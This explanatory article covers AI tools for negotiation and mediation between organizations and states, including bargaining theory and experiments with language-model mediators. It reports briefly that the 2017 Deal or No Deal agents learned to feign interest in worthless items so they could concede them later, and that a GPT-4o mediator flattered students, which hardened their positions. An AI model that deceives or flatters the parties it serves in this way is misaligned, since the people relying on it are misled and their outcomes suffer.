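# AI mediation and negotiation support between organizations and states

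## What AI negotiation support is and why it is proposed

AI negotiation support is software that helps parties prepare for a negotiation, conduct it, or find terms they can all accept. The parties may be two companies settling a contract, a ministry and its suppliers, or governments drafting a treaty. Such programs existed well before the current wave of AI, but for a long time they were used mainly in teaching. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, renewed interest in the idea because they can talk with negotiators about what they want and then draft the clauses. Some researchers now want to develop these tools faster than the market alone would, because they think companies and governments may need better ways of reaching agreement before AI becomes much more powerful.

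### Whom the system works for

An AI adviser helps one party prepare or respond, but that party does the negotiating. The adviser may suggest an offer or critique one the negotiator has already written. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) calls the second arrangement a coach and studies it separately because the human makes the first move. For most purposes, a coach is a kind of adviser, since it helps a single party and that party still makes the decisions. An AI delegate negotiates in the party's place. Advisers and delegates both work for one side, and their design does not require them to protect the other side's interests.

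An AI mediator is a neutral system that talks to all the parties and proposes terms but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose them. Its usefulness depends on hearing private information, meaning what one party knows about its own needs, limits or strength and the others do not. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, liken such a system to a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty of loyalty to a client, but with two clients whose interests partly conflict. Legal scholars disagree about whether a digital intermediary can carry such duties. One objection is that a company running one for profit also owes loyalty to its shareholders; a reply is that fiduciary law already covers people who serve several principals at once.

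The last role is drafting a common text for the whole group. Human mediators have done this for decades. The negotiation scholar Roger Fisher devised the "single negotiating text", in which a mediator writes one draft, collects each side's objections and rewrites it, so that nobody has to sign an opponent's document. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* recounts how Jimmy Carter used the method at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Egypt and Israel. The best-known AI counterpart is the Habermas Machine, which gathered the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements for them to endorse. Mediators often draft texts too, but a group can want a shared text without wanting anyone to broker a bargain.

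### A bargain over two issues

Suppose a university laboratory and a drug company are planning a joint study and must settle how freely the laboratory may publish and who owns the patents. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much they matter to it. The laboratory gives 70 points to publication and 30 to patents, while the company gives 30 to publication and 70 to patents. A party that gets everything it wants on an issue receives all the points it gave that issue, or a proportional share if it gets only part of what it wants.

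If the laboratory wins a share *p* of the publication issue and a share *q* of the patent issue, the scores are:

- laboratory: 70*p* + 30*q*
- company: 30(1 − *p*) + 70(1 − *q*)
- both together: 100 + 40(*p* − *q*)

The total depends only on the gap between *p* and *q*. Two negotiators who split both issues in the same proportion share exactly 100 points, however hard either of them bargains. To get more, they have to split the two issues in different proportions.

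| Deal | Laboratory | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split down the middle | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Laboratory wins publication, company wins patents | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Laboratory wins publication and a quarter of the patents | 77.5 | 52.5 | 130 |
| Laboratory wins publication and half of the patents | 85 | 35 | 120 |

The extra 40 points in the second row are joint gains, meaning value created for the parties together, here by trading issues they weigh differently. Moving from the first row to the second is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the first row to the third is also a Pareto improvement, although the laboratory gains 27.5 points and the company 2.5. A mediator that proposed the third row could truthfully say that it had helped both sides, but it would also have decided which side got nearly all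 of the benefit.

Whether the parties reach a deal depends on what each can get elsewhere. A party's reservation point is the worst deal it would still accept over no deal. If both reservation points are 40, the first three rows are acceptable to both parties, but the fourth is not, because the company would reject 35. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. This range is empty if, for example, each side could get 75 points on its own, because no division of 140 would satisfy both. Rowe adds in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching sheet, that a settlement then requires someone's reservation point to change.

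States have bargaining ranges too. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that because war is costly and risky, there are, under very broad conditions, settlements that both governments would prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why governments sometimes fail to find one.

A company that admits how much it wants the laboratory's patents invites the laboratory to charge for them. According to Yang and Nyarko, both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the side that discloses risks being exploited. People also miss trades because they assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt them, or because they cannot search through all the possible packages. Yang and Nyarko cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the *same* outcome on an issue still failed to agree on it about one time in five.

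### Computer support before language models

Early negotiation software attacked the search problem with numbers. Inspire, a system that Kersten and Noronha described in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (1997), went online in July 1996. It first asked each user to rate the importance of the issues and then the options within each issue. Next it showed the user a few complete packages and asked for a rating of each one as a whole. A regression turned the answers into a value for every option, using the model

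rating(*P*) = constant + Σᵢ Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ + error

where *u*ᵢⱼ is the value of option *j* on issue *i*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if package *P* contains that option and 0 if it does not.

From then on, Inspire showed each user a score for every offer they wrote or received, calculated from that user's point of view, and a graph of the bargaining over time. Until the two sides agreed, Inspire advised each of them. After they agreed, it acted as a mediator. It compared both sets of scores and checked whether the deal was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it remained. If the deal was not, Inspire showed both users several better packages. If the laboratory and the company had answered honestly, it would have found the 70/70 trade at once.

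Adding up the values assumes that what a party wants on one issue never depends on another, which is often untrue in real contracts. Somebody also had to fix the list of issues and options in advance. The numbers were less reliable than they looked, because Kersten and Noronha noticed that some users kept revising their stated preferences, apparently to get a satisfying graph. More than 300 people in seven places, from Finland to Korea, negotiated through Inspire in its first eight months, but it was used mainly for teaching and research. Kersten and Noronha conceded that people rarely used negotiation support systems in real negotiations, and later studies found that few pairs improved their deals in Inspire's post-settlement phase.

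Twenty years later, researchers tried to teach programs to bargain using human conversations. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, paid online workers to divide up books, hats and balls by chat. Each worker saw only their own values for the objects. In the 5,808 resulting dialogues, four in five pairs reached a deal. Nearly a quarter of those deals could have been better for one person without making the other worse off, even though each game had at most seven objects.

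A neural network trained only to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent messages but conceded too much. It averaged 4.7 points out of 10 against people, who averaged 5.8. Lewis and colleagues then had the program practice against a copy of the imitator, rewarding it for points, and had it simulate how the conversation might continue before choosing each message. The improved version averaged 4.6 points to its human opponents' 4.2, and 82% of its deals were Pareto-optimal. But it reached a deal in only 57% of conversations, down from 77% for the imitator, so anyone choosing an AI negotiator should probably consider both how well it scores and how often it reaches a deal. The agents also learned, without being programmed to do so, to feign interest in an object that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later.

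### What language models changed

The bargaining program could play only one game, with three kinds of object, and Inspire could use only the options on its forms. A language model can instead start from a conversation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested this with 38 students who were preparing for a dispute among roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or a set of linked modules running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The GPT-4o system's estimates of the students' preferences had 36% less error than the mediators'.

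The study is small, and it also found a side effect. The program affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human mediators' rate of 18.9%. Students who had talked to the program then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who had talked to a human rated them as slightly less important. This could make agreement harder, because a negotiator who cares strongly about every issue has less to trade. In a second study, new instructions reduced the program's rate of affirmation to 16.8%, so the flattery, at least, seems fixable.

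The other change is that language models can draft new terms. In an experiment by Yang and Nyarko, a language model privately interviewed the buyer and the seller of a web domain after they had struck a deal, then wrote a revised agreement for them to accept or refuse. Its proposals rarely changed the price, but they added other kinds of terms that the participants' own agreements almost never contained. Inspire could only recombine options that somebody had already listed. A language model can identify that the laboratory also wants time on the company's equipment, and so raise the total above 140.

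Improvements to a deal are harder to verify when its terms are in prose. When Inspire presented a package as better for both sides, anyone could check the claim against the stated scores. Prose terms usually have no scores, so the main sign that a new deal improves on the old one is that both parties accept it. Their acceptance is decent evidence if they understand what they are signing.

### The case for building it sooner

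Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest argument for speeding up this kind of AI in its April 2026 essay *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The essay is part of the group's series on AI tools for reasoning and coordination, which *Design sketches for a more sensible world* introduced in February 2026.

Forethought argues that people miss many mutually beneficial trades and waste a great deal on conflicts in which everyone loses. AI could help by processing more material than human negotiators can handle, especially when there are many parties. If it were secure enough, it could also take into account secrets that the parties would never reveal to each other. In Forethought's design, each party confides in its own AI delegate, and the delegates talk through a neutral mediator. Each delegate then returns to its party with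 a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more.

Competitive pressures, known as race dynamics, lead AI developers to move faster and less carefully than they would jointly choose. Forethought expects that better coordination would make it much more likely that developers could choose caution, if caution serves them collectively. It therefore says the benefits of coordination may be "close to necessary" for a safe transition to more powerful AI.

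Forethought supports speeding up the development of these tools even though it thinks their development is close to inevitable. It argues that early work can influence which versions people build, how seriously they take the risks and how widely the tools spread. It also expects diplomats to adopt the tools later than businesses, even though the stakes in diplomacy may be higher. The case for acceleration is therefore fairly good for tools that governments would use, but weak for tools that companies will pay for anyway.

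The essay also gives too little support for the step from missed deals to AI races. The laboratory and the company miss their trade because neither knows how much weight the other gives each issue. Two AI developers might understand each other perfectly and still not agree to slow down, because each expects the other to cheat. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone prefers now fails because someone will later gain by breaking it. The usual remedy is verification, which means checking that a party is doing what it agreed to do. Forethought lists confidential monitoring as a separate and technically harder project. It also grants that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist, and suggests starting with matters like the office thermostat, which are far removed from agreements between governments.

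### Two doubts, and what could settle them

One doubt is that the tools are dual use, serving harmful ends as readily as good ones. Forethought warns that confidential coordination could help people fix prices or plot a coup. The problem also arises within a single negotiation. A laboratory that learned the company's weights and reservation point could use that knowledge to offer the 70/70 trade, or to hold the company down to 40 points and keep almost 83 for itself.

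The other doubt is that there is little to evaluate the tools on, at least for states. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign-policy work. Governments keep their negotiations secret, and even with full access an evaluator would struggle to judge which outcomes were successes.

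The available evidence comes from five kinds of sources. Bargaining theory can establish limits that hold for any mediator, however capable, but only under its assumptions about what the parties know and want. In experiments with people, researchers often assign the payoffs and can therefore measure how much value a tool recovers, although the participants are usually strangers playing for small sums. Tests between AI agents are inexpensive enough to repeat thousands of times, which helps researchers find exploits, but they are a poor guide to how a government minister will react. Simulated diplomacy involves more parties and messier issues, but the participants don't bear the consequences of the agreements they reach. Only real use can show whether organizations will trust such a system with their secrets, and researchers can seldom compare the outcome with how the same talks would have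 gone without it.

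## What bargaining theory says a mediator can and cannot do

Two parties can have a wide bargaining range and still walk away without a deal. To find out why, economists imagine negotiators who are perfectly rational and know exactly what they want, and work out what still goes wrong. Real negotiators do worse, and a good mediator can correct some of their mistakes. But being more intelligent is not enough for a mediator to remove the failures that occur even between perfectly rational parties.

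### A sale in which both sides shade their price

A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. The seller's reservation point is her cost, *c*, and the buyer's is his value, *v*. Both are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and each party knows only its own. When *v* is higher than *c*, both parties gain from a sale at any price in between, and their combined gain is *v* − *c*.

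If both told the truth, every pair with a bargaining range would trade, which is half of all pairs. Write *g* for the gap between value and cost. Larger gaps are rarer, in proportion to 1 − *g*, so the average gain over all pairs, including those that do not trade, is

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

Suppose both parties write down a price at the same moment, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. A seller whose cost is 0.40 could honestly write 0.40. If she writes 0.41 instead, she gets slightly more in every sale that still happens, and she loses only the sales in which the buyer offered between 0.40 and 0.41, where she would have made almost nothing. She therefore gains by exaggerating her cost a little, and the buyer gains by understating his value for the same reason.

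Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) found a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing:

- the seller asks for ⅔*c* + 1/4
- the buyer offers ⅔*v* + 1/12

With these strategies, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 0.5. Only 9/32 of pairs trade, or about 28%. The parties miss about 44% of the sales worth making, but these are the sales with the smallest gains, so the average gain is still 9/64, about 84% of the ideal.

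### Why better rules do not solve the problem

The obvious suspect is the crude procedure. Perhaps the pair would do better with several rounds of offers, or with a mediator who heard both reservation points in confidence. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure fully solves the problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object, under these conditions:

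- Each party knows its own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a range in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worth making.
- Both parties are risk neutral, and the worth of the object to them does not depend on how much money they have.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, if both parties act in their own interest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

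The proof uses an idea called the revelation principle. Suppose that both parties play a procedure as well as they can, however many rounds, private meetings and bluffs it involves. A machine could replace that procedure by asking each party for its true value in confidence and then making the moves that party would have made. Anyone who could gain by lying to the machine could also have gained by playing the original procedure differently, so neither party has a reason to lie. Since such a machine can match the result of any procedure, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to prove the limit for these machines. The limit also applies to an AI mediator, however well it listens or reasons, because AI mediation is itself a procedure.

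A mediator could escape this limit with a large enough subsidy. It would charge the buyer the seller's stated cost and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither party's answer would then affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie. But the mediator would lose *v* − *c* on every sale, which is the whole gain from trade. The loss would average 1/6 per negotiation, counting those that end without a sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

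They also showed that Chatterjee and Samuelson's strategies already achieve the most that any unsubsidized procedure can in this example. A broker who controls the only channel between the parties and wants to maximize its own profit does much worse for them:

| Arrangement | Gap needed for a sale | Pairs that trade | Average gain | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full honesty | Any | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
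| Best procedure without a subsidy | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Profit-maximizing broker | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

The broker keeps half of the gain in the last row. A company that dominated AI mediation and took a cut of each deal would profit from blocking some good deals.

Some real negotiations do not meet the theorem's conditions, so it does not show that every confidential negotiation must waste something. If both parties know that the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, a fixed price between the two ranges always works. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 also works, but it fails once every value in between becomes even slightly possible. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a party's wealth has no effect on how much it values the object, and found that efficient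 trade is then possible if the parties' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

### Why governments fight when both would prefer a deal

Governments face the same difficulty, and failure can lead to war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon set aside wars that leaders start irrationally or because other people will suffer the harm, and looked for reasons why even rational governments might fight. He found three: private information that governments have reason to misrepresent, commitment problems, and indivisible issues. A mediator's chances are quite different in each case.

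Mediators have the most to offer when a dispute only looks indivisible. Two princes cannot both sit on the throne of Spain, but the one who gives way can receive money, territory or a concession on another matter. The rivals could also take turns or draw lots. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of his explanations for war because such arrangements are possible. Devising them is a large part of a mediator's work.

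*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. Even if nobody can divide the prize, a lottery with the same odds as the war would spare both sides the losses of fighting, so a bargaining range exists. But the loser could reject the result and fight anyway.

That makes it a commitment problem, which is much harder for a mediator to affect. Suppose two states dispute territory that yields 100 a year for two years. A war would cost each state 10, and the winner would keep the territory for the rest of the two years. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but the rising state would have an 85% chance of winning one next year.

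If the two states fight now, the declining state expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 and the rising state expects 50. Both would prefer to split each year's yield 70–30, which would give them 140 and 60 over the two years. But next year the rising state could expect 75 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 30, and the declining state could keep at most 25. Even if the declining state took all 100 in the first year, it would get at most 125 in total, less than the 130 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

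Neither state in this example has any secrets, so a mediator who only carried messages would change nothing. The cause of war here is a large, rapid shift in power, and Powell traced three kinds of war to it: wars to stop a rival's rise, wars in which striking first brings an advantage, and wars over assets that would strengthen whoever held them. A mediator could still suggest terms that slow the shift or break it into smaller steps, but the parties would need some way to check and enforce those terms.

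Private information explains fewer wars than one might expect. Powell pointed out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the sides usually understood each other's strength fairly well. He also argued that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. A mediator who had conveyed Hitler's aims accurately might only have made the war start sooner.

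### Why parties lie to a go-between

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, showed why rational governments would not tell a trusted mediator what they would never tell each other. Private information is still the problem that mediators most often claim to solve, in the hope that governments will confide in them.

In a version of their example, country A would win a war over territory worth 1 with a probability of 0.4, at a cost to itself of 0.1. War would cost country B either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, and only B knows which. B's reservation point is therefore either 0.5 or 0.1. A makes one final demand:

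- If A demands 0.5, B always accepts.
- If A demands 0.9, B accepts if war would cost it 0.5. Otherwise they fight, and A expects 0.3.

The tougher demand gives A 0.6 on average, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war. If war would hurt B only a little, B would like to say so and avoid the fight. But B would say the same if war would hurt it badly, because its share would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 if A believed it. A therefore ignores whatever B says.

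If a mediator passes on what it learns, B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. If the mediator never passes it on, B can safely be honest, but A learns nothing and makes the same demand as before. Fey and Ramsay proved that, in a broad class of crises where the uncertainty is about each side's costs, the parties can reach exactly the same outcomes through a mediator as by talking directly. This is true regardless of how many rounds of talks there are, whether they are private, or which side the mediator favors.

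The result assumes that the mediator knows only what the parties tell it, cannot check their claims, and has no power to reward or punish. It also assumes that either side can reject a settlement and fight. A mediator with its own information can do more. When India and Pakistan came close to war in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments US intelligence and war-game results suggesting that neither would benefit from fighting.

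The evidence from real disputes is consistent with the theory, but it is weaker than Fey and Ramsay suggest. They cite a statistical study by Savun that predicts success for 40% of mediators with good independent information and for 1% of those with none. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances, which also give the mediator leverage. Fey and Ramsay also cite as support an experiment in which 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only pass messages did not improve the average payoff, but pairs who had such a mediator reached agreement more often than pairs with no mediator.

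### When a confidential mediator does help

The result changes if the secret is military strength. What a country would gain by fighting depends on its opponent's strength but not on its opponent's costs, so a mediator can influence the country's choice by keeping it unsure how strong its opponent is. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) builds a model on this difference.

Suppose that war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1, and that each of two countries is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country expects 0.64 from fighting a weak one, which is left with 0.16. Evenly matched countries expect 0.40 each. If a strong country knows nothing about its opponent, it expects 0.52 from war and refuses an equal split. Solving the model for these numbers gives the mediator the following plan, based on what each country reports in private:

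- If both report that they are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split.
- If one reports that it is strong and the other that it is weak, the mediator proposes 0.64 for the strong one in 69% of cases and an equal split in the rest.
- If both report that they are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split in three cases out of seven and otherwise walks away, after which they fight.

A strong country that receives an equal split from the mediator cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given the odds, it would do no better by fighting, so it accepts. A weak country could pretend to be strong, but it would risk a war against a strong opponent. The overall chance of war is 14%. In direct talks, where each country announces its strength to the other, a strong country that learns its opponent is weak always insists on 0.64. This makes bluffing more tempting, so talks between countries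 that both claim to be strong must break down more often to deter it, and the chance of war rises to 21%.

Hörner and colleagues found that the plan works only if the mediator can commit to walking away. If the parties expect the mediator to keep looking for a deal whatever they report, mediation may do no better than direct talks. An AI mediator could have an advantage here, because the parties could inspect its rules beforehand and it would have no career to protect by producing an agreement. But developers who train a mediator to reach as many agreements as possible may teach it never to walk away, which would remove the threat that keeps the parties honest.

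A mediator can also help parties who do not yet know what a settlement is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that parties know this from the start. In *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024), a mediator goes back and forth between the parties while each gradually and privately discovers its own value. This procedure always allows an efficient settlement, which a mediator who meets the parties only once cannot guarantee. The assumption that parties start out unsure seems realistic, since many organizations enter negotiations without having settled their own priorities. The model also suggests that a patient AI interviewer could be useful for more than collecting facts.

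### Improving a deal after it is signed

The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed another way to weaken the incentive to conceal in 1985. In a post-settlement settlement, a neutral proposes a second deal after the parties have struck a first, and it replaces the first only if all accept. As Yang and Nyarko describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. The parties negotiate as usual and reach an agreement.
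2. A neutral mediator talks to each of them separately and in confidence about what they want.
3. The mediator drafts a new agreement that it expects both to prefer.
4. Each party accepts or refuses the draft. Unless both accept, the first agreement stands.

The order matters because a secret is most valuable while the terms are still open. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch will hide the deadline at first, since the seller could hold out for more. After they agree on a price, the buyer can mention the deadline and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which site the buyer preferred, and that site was also the cheapest for them to serve. Only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so could drive down the price, but 94% of winners recommended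 it afterward.

Yang and Nyarko's conclusion that disclosure at this stage can at worst bring no benefit is true only in comparison with the signed deal. If the laboratory and the drug company had signed the 50–50 deal, the company could not end up below 50 by now admitting how much it wanted the patents, but the mediator might offer it 52.5 when 70 was possible. Each party still has some reason to shade its answers, because those answers affect how the mediator divides the new gains. What a party discloses could also hurt it the next time the two negotiate.

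Parties who expect the second round may also behave differently in the first. Suppose the laboratory and the company know that a mediator will later look for the largest equal gain in points for both. A first deal of 50–50 becomes 70–70, but a first deal of 60–40 becomes 76–56. The side that bargains hard in the first round therefore still ends up with more, 76 points instead of 70, even though the total falls from 140 to 132. The laboratory also has a new reason to hold on to patent rights it barely wants, because it can trade them back later. If both sides bargain too hard or hold on to too much, they may never reach a first deal for the mediator to improve.

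The theorem about buyers and sellers also applies to the two rounds combined, because the revelation principle covers any sequence of steps. In the sale of a single object, a post-settlement settlement adds nothing, because pairs who don't trade have no agreement to improve and those who do have no gains left to find. The procedure can help only when the parties have several issues to trade or have overlooked something.

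The poor results from Inspire's post-settlement phase may be due more to the software than to the idea. In one large study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs reached an inefficient agreement, but only 52 of them entered the phase and only 21 improved their deal. Inspire relied on preferences that users had stated before the talks and could not revise afterward, and users had to reopen the bargaining themselves to improve a deal. Yang and Nyarko's own test used a language model as the neutral third party and avoided these obstacles.

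### What AI could change within these limits

AI's most certain effect is to lower the cost of mediation. Mediation is free in the models, but human mediators charge fees too high for most small deals. A cheap AI mediator would make it practical to look for improvements in ordinary contracts. If several companies offered one, competition would also make it harder for any of them to act like the profit-maximizing broker.

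AI could also handle more issues at once. Ten issues with four options each produce more than a million possible packages, which a program can search and a human negotiator cannot. A larger number of issues can even loosen the theoretical limits. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the buyer–seller problem to two assets and found that full efficiency is sometimes possible. It depends on who owns the assets and how they fit together:

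- If each party owns one of two patents that are worth more together, both may be keen to complete the pair, and efficient trade is possible. If one party owns both patents, it is impossible.
- If the patents are substitutes, the pattern reverses, and efficient trade is possible only when one party owns both. This result relies on cases in which the owner would be better off with one patent than with two, for instance because each carries maintenance fees.

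Other economists have shown that linking many independent decisions can bring parties close to an efficient outcome. A party may plausibly exaggerate how much it cares about one issue, but it cannot do so for all of fifty linked issues if the rules limit how many it may call vital. The 100 points that the laboratory and the company divided between their two issues worked the same way on a small scale. This gives an AI mediator a reason to bundle many small disputes into one negotiation instead of settling them one at a time.

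Adding parties can reduce or increase the loss from private information, depending on what is being negotiated. In a market for ordinary goods, the loss shrinks toward zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. When a group must pay for something everyone shares, such as cleaner air, the loss grows with the size of the group, because each member can understate how much it cares and leave others to pay. AI could keep track of 190 governments' positions in a climate negotiation, but it would not remove their incentive to understate how much they care.

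The most unusual possibility is an AI mediator whose operators can erase its memory. Human mediators remember what they hear, and may later work for a rival. If an AI system reliably erased everything except the final proposal, the parties would have less reason to fear that what they said would leak or be used against them in future negotiations. The proposal itself could still reveal information. In Hörner and colleagues' model, a strong country that receives 0.64 can infer that its opponent is weak. Forethought also concedes that parties will sometimes do better by misleading even a perfectly discreet mediator. It hopes for designs in which lying seldom helps, gains little, or is hard to time well.

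Forgetting may matter most because it would let a mediator check what the parties tell it. A company that trusted the hardware might open its accounts to a system that could confirm one figure and then delete the rest. The mediator would then have evidence, whereas Fey and Ramsay's result assumes that it has only the parties' claims. This would work for production costs, stockpiles and delivery dates, but not for a government's willingness to bear casualties, which no file could prove.

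## Experiments with a neutral AI mediator

Researchers have begun testing AI mediators in negotiations over several issues, where in theory they can help most. Most participants are volunteers who negotiate invented disputes by text, and they usually like the AI's proposals. It is less clear how much value the AI creates for them, because the experiment with the most impressive results did not measure it.

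### Revising the sale of a web domain

Yang and Nyarko ran their experiment in January 2026 with 344 American adults recruited online. They adapted a Harvard teaching case in which a geography teacher has bought a web domain by mistake and the owner of a small business wants it. Each pair bargained by chat and could make binding offers that included a price and any other terms. Participants earned $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. They did not compete with each other for the bonus, but a pair that failed to agree got none.

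In the control group, the first deal was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, interviewed each side privately for three minutes after the first deal. It had the deal and the chat log, but not the confidential instructions that told each side what it wanted. Participants could describe those instructions to it or paste them in. Each side then saw the AI's proposed deal next to the first one and privately accepted or refused the proposal.

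Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. Participants who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. They also thought the agreement was fairer and the process better, and believed the other side was happier.

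The AI proposals had the same price as the original deals in 73 of the 75 pairs and a lower price in the other two. Only 12 of the original deals included any term besides the price, but every AI proposal did. Seventy proposals covered the closing date or payment method, and 65 covered who would handle the transfer and pay its fees. Some added guarantees about the domain or restrictions on what the parties could do later.

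### How much the new terms were worth

Yang and Nyarko conclude from the acceptance rate that the mediator routinely found Pareto improvements. That inference would be reasonable if participants had to carry out the contracts, but nobody had a domain to transfer or a fee to pay, so a seller who promised a quick transfer took on no work. The researchers also told participants that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than price. Some may have accepted a longer contract because they expected the researchers to judge it more favorably.

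Even sincere acceptance shows only that both sides preferred the new deal, not by how much. After a 50–50 deal, the laboratory and the drug company would accept 52 points each as readily as 70 each. Unlike acceptance rates, points assigned by the experimenter would distinguish these proposals and show when someone had accepted a deal that left them worse off.

The satisfaction ratings have a different weakness. The control group went straight from their deal to the survey, while the other participants first had an attentive private conversation with a system that the instructions had presented as a way to find "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention, the friendly label or a wish to please the researchers could account for part of the increase. They suggest an active control, in which the comparison group also does something after the deal. For example,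 an AI could interview both sides and then return their original agreement in neater wording.

A standard contract for domain sales might be an even better comparison, because it would also cover payment dates, transfer fees and ownership without requiring anyone to confide in a mediator. If pairs accepted it as often as they accepted the AI's proposals, the private interviews would have added little.

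The interviews may have added something, because participants wanted different things. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other topic, but only 29 of the 105 participants whose view was clear enough to classify wanted it. A closing deadline was more popular, with 53 of 80 in favor. An interviewer can ask each participant about these terms, while a template would have to include or omit them for everyone.

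### Why earlier software persuaded so few people

Earlier software for improving signed deals had much less success. *Using Computers to Realize Joint Gains in Negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) presented Negotiation Assistant, a program that scored each side's offers and suggested better packages. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) examined early users of Inspire, who negotiated a sale of bicycle parts with four issues and 180 possible packages. The large study of Inspire that Yang and Nyarko cite is *Why Can't We Settle Again?* (Gettinger, Filzmoser and Koeszegi, 2016).

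| System and study | Could improve their deal | Entered the second round | Improved or replaced it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation Assistant, Rangaswamy and Shell | 14 pairs | 6 | 3 | 21% |
| Inspire, Cray and Kersten | 318 people | 66 | about 40 | 13% |
| Inspire, Gettinger and colleagues | 163 pairs | 52 | 21 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mediator, Yang and Nyarko | 75 pairs | all 75 | 65 | 87% |

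The last row uses an easier test than the others. With the GPT-4.1 mediator, any replacement deal that both sides accepted counted as a success. The older programs compared deals using the preferences users had stated, so agreeing to a new deal was not enough.

The second round was also optional in the older systems, and most users skipped it. In the study by Gettinger and colleagues, 40% of the pairs who entered it improved their deal, but only 13% of all pairs did. The overall rate would probably have been below 40% even if every pair had entered, since the pairs who did enter were the ones most willing to keep negotiating. Still, Yang and Nyarko sent everyone to the mediator automatically, which could explain a good part of the gap.

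Many people turned down a second round even though it could not leave them worse off. Cray and Kersten found that 65% of these users called the scores very or extremely useful, compared with 60% of those who continued. How friendly the other side had seemed and how much time was left made no difference to the decision. People who had exchanged more offers were more likely to continue, perhaps because they had built up momentum or because a hard negotiation had left them less satisfied with the result.

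Yang and Nyarko's explanation is that the older systems relied on outdated preferences and made users reopen the bargaining. Participants likewise told Rangaswamy and Shell that their preferences had shifted during the talks and that going back to the other side revived the unpleasant part of bargaining. Even among the pairs who entered Inspire's second round, only about half exchanged two or more messages. The language model needs only a short interview and a yes or no from each side.

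Leaving the price unchanged probably helped too. Price was one of Inspire's four issues, so a package with a higher total score could still give a user a worse price. A web-domain seller who sees the same $2,500 in both columns has much less to worry about. But a mediator that never changes the price will miss some good trades, for example when a buyer would pay more for help moving the website.

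The higher acceptance rate also doesn't show who benefits. *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (2023) tested an older kind of neutral procedure on deals between parties with unequal power. Adjusted Winner gives each issue to the side that values it more, then shifts shares until both have equal points. In this laboratory experiment, it improved the results overall, but the stronger party was likely to gain the most. Neutral mediation may therefore fail to correct an imbalance of power between organizations.

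### Stepping into an argument

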